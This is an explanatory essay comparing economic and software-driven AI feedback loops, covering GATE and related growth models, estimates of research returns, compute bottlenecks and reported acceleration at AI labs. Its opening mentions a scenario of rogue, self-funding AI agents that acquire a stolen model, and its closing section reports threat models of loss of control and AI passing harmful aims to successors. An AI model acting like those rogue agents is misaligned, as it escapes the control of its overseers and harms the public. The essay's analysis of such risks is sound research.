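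The scenario's author expects no more than a few million rogue instances for a similar reason: the leading models take a lot of compute to run. The agents in the scenario also have too little compute to develop better models. They become more capable mainly by acquiring models that others have built, as when a stolen model replaces most of the earlier ones.

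## What do models of the whole economy say about the loop?

Self-funding agents soon run short of customers and chips because their growth adds little to either. AI growth across a whole economy could add to both, because AI raises total output, people and firms spend the extra income, and some of it pays for more chips.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI could raise economic output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years with arguments for "explosive growth", in which world output grows by more than 30 percent a year.

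Two models follow the loop through the economy. Epoch AI released the first, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in March 2025. The second, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), is the basis of the eigenvalue test. Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was the forerunner of both. In it, he estimated how much training compute AI would need to do all human work, and how much less it would need to start affecting the economy noticeably. His median estimate for all human work was 10^36 operations. The largest training run in GATE's starting year took about 5 × 10^25.

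### Once round GATE

*GATE* (2025) models a planner who divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner aims to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time, and in the default version knows in advance how automation will unfold. AI never has to earn the money for its own compute, because the planner can spend anyone's income on chips years before the chips produce anything, if the eventual gain is large enough.

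**From money to compute.** The planner's purchases add to the stock of hardware, and wear removes 30 percent of it a year. Multiplying the stock by software efficiency gives *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Better chip designs help only the chips bought afterwards, unlike better algorithms, which raise the effective compute of the whole stock at once.

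**Research.** Hardware and software efficiency follow equations of the same form:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ is set so that the equation matches recent progress, φ measures how much harder improvements become to find, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Doubling software efficiency makes further software progress 20 percent slower, while doubling hardware efficiency makes further hardware progress 5 percent slower. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which by default is about 10,000 times the starting level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

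**From compute to automation.** The planner splits effective compute between training and inference. Below a lower threshold, more training compute automates no new tasks. Between that threshold and an upper one, where all tasks are automated, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same number of additional tasks. If the thresholds are a factor of 10^8 apart and AI already does 4 percent of tasks, each tenfold increase automates another 12 percent of tasks. Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. By default, a 100-fold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

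Inference compute also determines how many "digital workers" do each automated task. In the default settings, replacing one person at the easiest task takes 10^15 operations a year, which Nvidia's H100 chip can do in a second. The hardest task takes a billion times as many, which would require about 33 of these chips running all year.

**From automation to output.** Human and digital workers add up within each task. The tasks combine into total labour, which combines with capital to produce output. Tasks are complements, so doing far more of one adds little to output if another falls behind. The planner divides the larger output, and the loop starts again.

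### What the model predicts

According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), investment in compute could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way. Even on conservative assumptions, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

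With its default settings, the model also puts AI investment at $25 trillion in 2025 and world economic growth at 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI call this extremely unlikely.

The investment makes sense for the planner. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. If spending $25 trillion brought full automation forward by a year, and AI then did most of that work, society would get its money back quickly. A company would get back much less, because sellers of AI have so far captured only a small part of the value consumers get from it.

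*GATE* has three optional frictions that make the planner more like a real investor:

- An "R&D wedge" makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as a company might if rivals could copy its results.
- Uncertainty makes the planner consider that automation might stop early. It learns whether this is true only by training larger models.
- A limit on labour movement prevents people whose tasks AI takes over from moving to other tasks.

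Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to a factor of ten and found that initial investment barely changed. When they added a 50 percent chance that automation would never pass 30 percent of tasks, initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. With all three frictions included, growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

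The wedge is a weak test of the value-capture problem because it lowers only the perceived returns to research. Investors who buy servers must also leave much of the value to customers, and the planner ignores this. Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower than the model's. They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but accept that investors may see problems the model leaves out. If so, the growth forecasts are undermined too, since the model's early growth depends on investment that hasn't happened.

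Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the model at length for Epoch AI, and Korinek, a co-author of the second model, also gave feedback. Epoch AI says in the documentation that the model's results are not forecasts and are most useful for their general pattern. Some results may be errors in the optimisation, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result persists.

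GATE's results near full automation need particular care because the model assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots. This assumption matters most when the remaining tasks are physical. GATE also holds all technology outside AI constant. Models of this kind tend to predict that growth levels off after full automation, and the technical paper recommends testing this result with a fuller model.

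### When AI also does the research

In GATE, more capable AI helps research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. It doesn't make each dollar of research more productive. Davidson and colleagues include both effects. In their model, a *technological loop* links research in different sectors, and an *economic loop* runs through output, which pays for further research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

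A made-up example, much simpler than their model, shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does all software research, and each 1 percent improvement in software raises the research effort needed to keep up the pace by 1.4 percent. Chip efficiency is easier to improve, since Davidson's 2023 estimate, which GATE also uses, implies a rise of only about 0.19 percent. Suppose also that where AI does 5 percent of the work, 1 percent more AI labour adds 0.05 percent to the result.

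| What AI automates | Extra software research effort for each 1% better software |
|---|---|
| Software research only | 1.00% |
| Also 5% of chip research | 1.36% |
| Also 5% of work in the rest of the economy | 1.46% |
| 50% of work in the rest of the economy instead | 4.2% |

In the first row, better software makes the AI researchers 1 percent more productive. This is less than the 1.4 percent needed, so progress slows down. In the second row, they also help design chips that are 0.36 percent more efficient, which lets more AI researchers run on the same budget. The combined gain is still just short of 1.4 percent. In the third row, AI also raises output, and a constant share of output goes to chips. The chip budget therefore grows by 0.07 percent, chips improve slightly more than before, and progress speeds up.

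Five percent automation can therefore be enough to cross the threshold, but only because software research was already close to it. If keeping up the pace took 2 percent more effort instead of 1.4 percent, the third row would fall well short of the threshold. The economic loop is weak in that row because AI does so little of the economy's work, and it makes a much bigger difference when AI does half of that work.

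Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years, though this result depends heavily on how fast research gets harder. In GATE, AI has to be able to do about 50 to 70 percent of all tasks before growth passes 30 percent a year. GATE has no loop in which AI researchers improve AI research directly, which helps explain the difference.

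### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The most common objection to explosive growth is that whatever AI does badly will hold back the economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs people to move patients and carry out operations, so it can't treat many more patients without more of those workers.

GATE's production function shows how strong this effect can be. The next table gives the maximum rise in output if AI did an unlimited amount of every automated task while the capital stock stayed the same. The parameter ρ sets how easily one task can substitute for another. Its default value is −0.65, and the strictest value in GATE's range is −5.

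| Tasks automated | Default, workers change tasks | Default, workers can't | Strictest, workers change tasks | Strictest, workers can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.09 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times | 6 times | 1.35 times |

On the model's strictest setting, automating 90 percent of the economy raises output by only about a third if workers can't change tasks. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. On the default setting, automating 30 percent of the economy nearly doubles output if workers move to the remaining tasks.

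Potlogea and Ho expected Baumol effects to restrain growth in GATE more than they did. In their June 2025 reassessment, growth could exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, and it usually still accelerated greatly under much stricter bottlenecks. They were reluctant to keep adding frictions until the model's results looked more believable, because at some point they would be choosing the results themselves.

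Growth of 20 percent a year at 30 percent automation can't last unless automation continues. If output can rise only 1.8-fold, it reaches its limit after about three years at that rate, or about five years if capital grows in step with output. In GATE, AI automates more tasks during those years, which raises the limit before the economy reaches it. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

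The disagreement is then about whether AI will keep learning to do the hard tasks. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute and better algorithms, so every bottleneck is temporary. The technical paper lists reasons why this could be wrong. Training data may run out, especially for physical work, and laws may reserve some jobs, such as that of a judge, for people. New tasks may also appear as old ones disappear. A single fixed ρ can't represent how people and AI will depend on each other as AI changes.

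Other omissions make the model too cautious. GATE leaves out how AI could speed up research in medicine, energy or materials. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither side should be very confident. That seems right, though the model is better evidence that bottlenecks need not stop growth than it is for any particular growth rate.

### The limit set by GDP

Spending on compute can grow faster than the economy only until it reaches the largest share of output that people will allow. GATE starts with compute spending of $200 billion a year and world output of $110 trillion. If that spending doubled every year while output grew by 3 percent, it would pass 10 percent of output after about six years and equal all of it after nine and a half. The real limit would come sooner because people need some of that output for food and other consumption.

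Limiting spending doesn't limit compute to the same degree, because each dollar buys more over time. In GATE's starting year, hardware efficiency improves at a rate of 27.5 percent a year and software efficiency at 70 percent. If those rates lasted for six years, a dollar would buy about 350 times as much effective compute. With spending 64 times as high, the world would buy roughly 22,000 times as much effective compute a year. If the largest training run grew in proportion, it would reach about 10^30 operations. That might be enough to automate a great deal of work, but if Davidson's 2023 median was right, it would be a million times too small.

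Research budgets run into the same limit. With GATE's default exponents, research spending would have to grow about fivefold every year to keep software efficiency growing at 70 percent a year. Spending that started at $5 billion would reach the whole world's output in a little over six years. If research budgets instead grew by 3 percent a year, along with the economy, software would eventually improve by only about 1.3 percent a year and hardware by 5.5 percent.

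Both models answer the objection by making output itself grow faster. Suppose that AI can do every task in GATE and that every kind of spending rises by 1 percent along with output. In the long run, the default exponents then imply that hardware efficiency rises by 1.8 percent and software efficiency by 0.4 percent. Together with the extra 1 percent spent on chips, effective compute rises by about 3.3 percent. Labour accounts for 65 percent of production in GATE and capital for the other 35 percent, so output rises by

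0.65 × 3.3 + 0.35 × 1 ≈ 2.5 percent

The loop elasticity is about 2.5, and growth speeds up without compute taking a larger share of output.

This lasts only until hardware and software near their ceilings. After that, 1 percent more spending buys 1 percent more chips and machines, which produce 1 percent more output. The loop elasticity is exactly one, and the economy grows at a constant rate. That rate would be 20 percent if each dollar of machines produced 50 cents of output a year, the planner reinvested 60 percent of that output, and a tenth of the machines wore out each year. In the models reviewed in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, likewise has dramatic effects.

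A fixed input would weaken this result. GATE has an optional one, which can represent land or natural resources, but it is off by default. If this input accounted for 10 percent of production, the final loop elasticity would be 0.9 and growth would gradually fade.

The GDP limit therefore matters most in the years before AI can do much of the world's work. During that time, AI spending can rise quickly by taking a larger share of output, but output growth hardly speeds up. If that share reaches its limit before automation has gone far enough to speed up growth, the loop slows to something closer to the pace of the ordinary economy. In GATE, the planner avoids this problem by committing a fifth or more of world output to AI at the start, whereas real companies would have to persuade investors to commit that much.

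### Where the delays went

In GATE's equations, money spent on hardware becomes working hardware immediately. The model treats the difficulty of expanding quickly as an extra cost instead of a wait. The paper bases this cost partly on a sample of 635 factory projects, in which chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. From this it takes a two-year timescale for expansion, and it also assumes that costs rise very steeply, with an exponent of 4. These default values give the following costs:

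| Hardware bought in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost compared with the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

These costs are high. Even replacing worn-out hardware costs 2.3 times the normal price. But in the model, a planner willing to pay 39 times the normal price can triple the world's stock of chips within a year, before allowing for wear. In reality, no amount of money would finish a factory within that year if it takes two years to build.

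A delay and a high price also slow growth differently. Suppose that all new capital takes two years to build, and ignore wear. The effect depends on how fast the economy would have grown without the delay:

| Yearly growth without a delay | Yearly growth with a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 300% | 66% |

Construction time matters little in studies of ordinary growth, but it becomes one of the main limits on explosive growth. The table probably overstates the effect on AI as a whole, because better software can get more out of chips that are already running.

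GATE runs in one-year steps, but this isn't an assumption about cycle time. The technical paper says that other step lengths give similar answers if they are short enough. It also says that electricity supply and chip manufacturing could restrict growth in ways that the model's extra costs don't fully capture.

The model by Davidson and colleagues must include even less delay. By Ord's theorem, a loop can reach a singularity only if its cycle times shrink towards zero, so their simulation can't impose a fixed minimum wait on every route round the loop.

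As with Solomonoff's sequence, the simulation could still be a good guide to the years before the singularity. For example, a constructed curve that reaches infinity after six years because its loop elasticity stays at 1.5 has grown tenfold after 4.1 years and a hundredfold after 5.4 years. It grows another hundredfold in the next six and a half months, and all the remaining growth happens in the last three weeks. Even a short delay would rule out the growth in those last three weeks, while a two-year wait for new chip factories would change the curve much earlier.

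The loops most likely to sustain accelerating progress may also be the slowest. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop could do so alone at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for the chip-technology loop and 80 percent for the chip-production loop. If software can't accelerate without the other two loops, as in the constructed example above, each further speed-up has to wait for someone to design, build and install better chips.

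## How does the loop compare with an intelligence explosion driven by software?

A developer can improve its AI by finding better ways to train and run models on the chips it already has. If AI systems do that research, each improvement helps them find the next one. This software loop needs no new customers or factories, so each cycle could be much shorter than in the resource loop. But with compute fixed, the loop can keep speeding up only if the AI systems grow in number or ability faster than discoveries get harder to make.

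### When software research speeds itself up

Economists describe research of this kind with a *semi-endogenous* growth model, in which research produces growth but steady growth requires an ever larger research effort. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of software, measured for instance by how many AI researchers it can run on a given set of chips. Then

dA/dt = c × effort^λ × A^(1−β)

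and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × effort^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the rate for the same effort. A fixed team of human researchers therefore makes slower and slower progress.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ > β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Once AI does all the research, r is also the first term of condition (4).

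Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 papers and 18 papers, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they take 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they last only 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, all the doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

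Progress can be very fast even while it is slowing down. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Counting AI researchers as if they were all alike is a simplification. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, which gets more research out of each chip on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, which extends the range of those tasks. Running more copies on the same chips may add little by itself if none of them can do the remaining tasks.

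### Estimating the return to research

Past research by humans provides evidence on r. If software has improved at a steady rate while the research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. In the equation, r then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort in image recognition by the number of researchers in the field. They added a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. In that estimate, algorithms typically became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent.

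| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They considered image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, though its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raised the estimate, perhaps by a factor of two, because techniques such as fine-tuning add to the gains from better training. They allowed up to another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. This gave an r of roughly 1 to 4.

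Finally, they cut the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments each year, while in an explosion driven by software alone, compute would not grow. All these adjustments are judgements, and the last one matters most for whether the estimate clears the threshold, since halving 1.4 gives 0.7. The result is so far better evidence that acceleration is possible than that it is likely.

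Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that full automation would initially make software progress about eight times as fast. On these assumptions, they estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

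### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

A million AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would have to share its compute for experiments. How much this limits them depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The table shows what happens to research effort as labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

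| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

When the elasticity is above one, acceleration still requires only that r be above one. When it is exactly one, the share of research effort that comes from compute no longer grows, which lowers r. For example, Chan and colleagues' average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β give an r of 1.4. If labour accounts for half of research effort, r falls to 0.7 and progress slows.

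When the elasticity is below one, effort hits a ceiling, and progress then speeds up only if discoveries get easier as software improves. But if they did, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

They estimated the elasticity from how much compute and staff OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If the companies chose the cheapest mix of the two, the increase in their compute per employee shows how well one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, well above one, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

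They then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help in this version, because they increase the effective size of the largest model as much as they increase the compute available for experiments.

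The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

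Much depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. But if this ability stays constant, it only multiplies the number of useful experiments by a fixed factor. To remove the ceiling, AI researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments as the largest models grow.

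### The 15 percent threshold

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a one percent improvement in software raises research effort by less than one percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the software loop for this stage by multiplying three numbers:

- the return to research, which is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while staff and chips have grown at a similar rate;
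- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI); and
- the 6.5 points by which the index rises when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by *e*, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more training compute.

The product exceeds one if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

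The comparison with experience starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives a loop elasticity of (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5, or 0.56.

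Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' reports about their own work, which is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises that effort by only 59 percent. That is about 3 percent per point, which lowers the loop elasticity to 0.19.

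The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. But progress that fast would add 15 points a year to the index by itself. The best models have gained only about 14 points a year, and part of that came from larger training runs, so the tenfold figure doesn't fit well with the other numbers in the calculation.

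Both 0.56 and 0.19 are averages over a period when AI's usefulness for research was rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point on the index probably helps research more than the average point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test in which AI and human researchers chose between possible next steps in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

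### What the laboratories report

The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

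METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that these can't explain why it lasted.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted much of the material that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

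The pace of progress can double even if the loop elasticity is below one. When the elasticity is 0.56, a one percent gain in capability leads to a further gain of 0.56 percent, which leads to another of 0.31 percent, and so on. If everything else keeps growing at its old rate, the pace eventually rises to 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3 times what it was, and stays there. By the same formula, a pace of 1.9 times the old one corresponds to an elasticity of 0.47, or 0.42 if AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration. The true elasticity is higher if the full effect has yet to arrive.

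Anthropic's staff now report much larger gains. Those who use its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. To pass the 15 percent threshold, productivity has to double within about 4.5 index points. Anthropic's index would rise that much in about two months if it grows at 1.9 times the usual 14 points a year. Even if the figures are accurate and apply to research as a whole, a doubling in a few months puts the loop near the threshold and not clearly above it.

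A better measure may be what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. When OpenAI asked its researchers this, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff (*Research acceleration*, 2026). If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents make a team about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12 times. Part of the gap may arise because the question was hypothetical and the companies differ, but people may also find it easier to notice how much faster they write code than how little the whole project speeds up.

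Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires a pace twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached this threshold, but by November it said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.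 In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar extrapolation but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The acceleration would not compound in this way at an elasticity of about 0.5, so these forecasts depend on the elasticity continuing to rise.

### From software to chips to factories

Software is the first of three technical loops that Forethought expects AI to take over, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect data on their own staff doing it. Chip design should come later, because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at other companies and engineers have to test new hardware physically. Chip production should come last because it needs capable robots.

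The delays increase in the same order, from months to years. However, the slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating, and they add to the faster ones. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent for all three. The estimates are for full automation and leave out regulation and conflict.

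The resource loop connects progress in software, chip design and chip production. A software improvement can spread to every chip a company already has, but a better chip design has no effect until someone buys chips built to it, and a chip factory needs financing years before it produces anything.

| | Software loop | Resource loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per cycle | Above one if research finds any improvement | About 0.93 at Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026 |
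| Loop elasticity, very roughly | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Cycle time | Seconds for a new scaffold, about three months for a new model | 12 to 18 months for compute ordered ahead, less for spare servers at a higher price |
| Main bottleneck | Compute for experiments | Paying customers, then chips and power |
| Evidence | Test scores, staff surveys and the history of research | Company accounts covering about three years |

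The gains differ because algorithms don't wear out. Software stays as good as it was if a year of research finds nothing, but a company whose sales fall short for a year can no longer pay for all its servers. The software loop therefore has no minimum size of its own, though it runs on compute that somebody has to pay for.

Both loops also have a minimum cycle time. Ord showed that this rules out infinite growth in finite time, however high the elasticity is. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. That would shorten the software cycle but not the time it takes to build a data centre.

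### How each loop helps the other

When a shortage of chips limits research, money can raise that limit. In the last row of the substitution table, unlimited AI labour only doubles research effort, but a company that also doubles its compute can quadruple it. If research effort then grows in step with the world's stock of chips, by about 3.3-fold a year, and the return to research is 1, software also improves 3.3-fold a year. That is close to its present pace, so money would sustain software progress without making it explosive.

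How the company uses the new chips also matters. If the bottleneck is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest model, doubling the compute for both experiments and the final training run leaves that number unchanged. To run more of them, the company would have to increase its compute for experiments faster than its compute for the largest model, giving up some immediate capability for better algorithms later.

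Anthropic could also take compute away from customers, but it would gain little. It already uses at least 66 percent of its compute for research, training and internal work, so cutting off every user would raise that amount by about half at most, and would end the revenue that pays for the servers. A sudden advance in software would therefore have to run mainly on chips the company already had or could rent at short notice, since new data centres would take too long to build.

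Software progress also helps the loop, and this help comes faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a company's models gain about 7 points on the ECI with no extra training compute. If each point brings in 17 percent more revenue, the rate that AI Futures Project observed, those 7 points triple the company's revenue. If half of the observed growth came from wider adoption instead, the 7 points raise revenue by about 70 percent. The company needs more servers, however, if customers use the better model more. More efficient software also lets each server handle more requests, but if rivals make the same improvement, much of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices.

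The two loops strengthen each other, so together they could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. As a rough illustration, suppose the software loop has a gain of 0.56 and the money loop through training compute has a gain of 0.33, the lowest of the earlier estimates for that loop. Revenue also pays for research, and if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, this adds another 0.22. The total is 1.11, which is above the threshold. If the software loop's gain is 0.19 instead, the total is 0.74, which is below it.

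The available numbers are too rough to show whether the total gain is above or below one. But they do show that a test of the software loop alone, with compute held fixed, can miss acceleration that is possible when revenue buys more compute. Any acceleration that depends on new data centres would still take years to build up.

### What would follow

Chan and colleagues describe what a software explosion might look like. Their September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson, Eth and Korinek are also authors, so the paper's support for the argument isn't fully independent of the earlier estimates.

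They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. If future systems matched top researchers at the same running cost, OpenAI's compute could do the daily work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. If r stayed at its average past value of 1.4 and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Anthropic orders much of its compute about that far ahead, so the resource loop might complete only one cycle in that time.

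The paper expects such an explosion to bring forward medical cures and other benefits by years or decades, and it describes three dangers:

- **Too little time to adapt.** AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.
- **Loss of control.** As people do less of the research, they may lose the knowledge they need to spot problems. A system with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors.
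- **Concentrated power.** A company or state with a small lead could quickly become so capable that courts, rivals and other governments could no longer restrain it.

Chan and colleagues accept that these dangers might not arise. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is good at everything else, and new technology would still have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains. AI could also speed up safety research.

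They want governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Outsiders could use those figures to estimate the software loop much more accurately. They also want governments to consider limiting how fast capabilities may rise, and to prepare emergency plans, because an explosion could move faster than governments can make policy.

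Growth through the resource loop is easier for outsiders to see than growth driven by software, because it shows up in company accounts, chip orders and construction sites. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking hardware. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute would miss a company that became far more capable on the chips it already had.

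The two routes would also distribute power differently. Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to favour whoever owns the chips and algorithms at the time. An explosion that also needed better chips would give some power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands because of their chip industries. If it needed many more factories, countries with a large industrial base, such as China, could matter much more.
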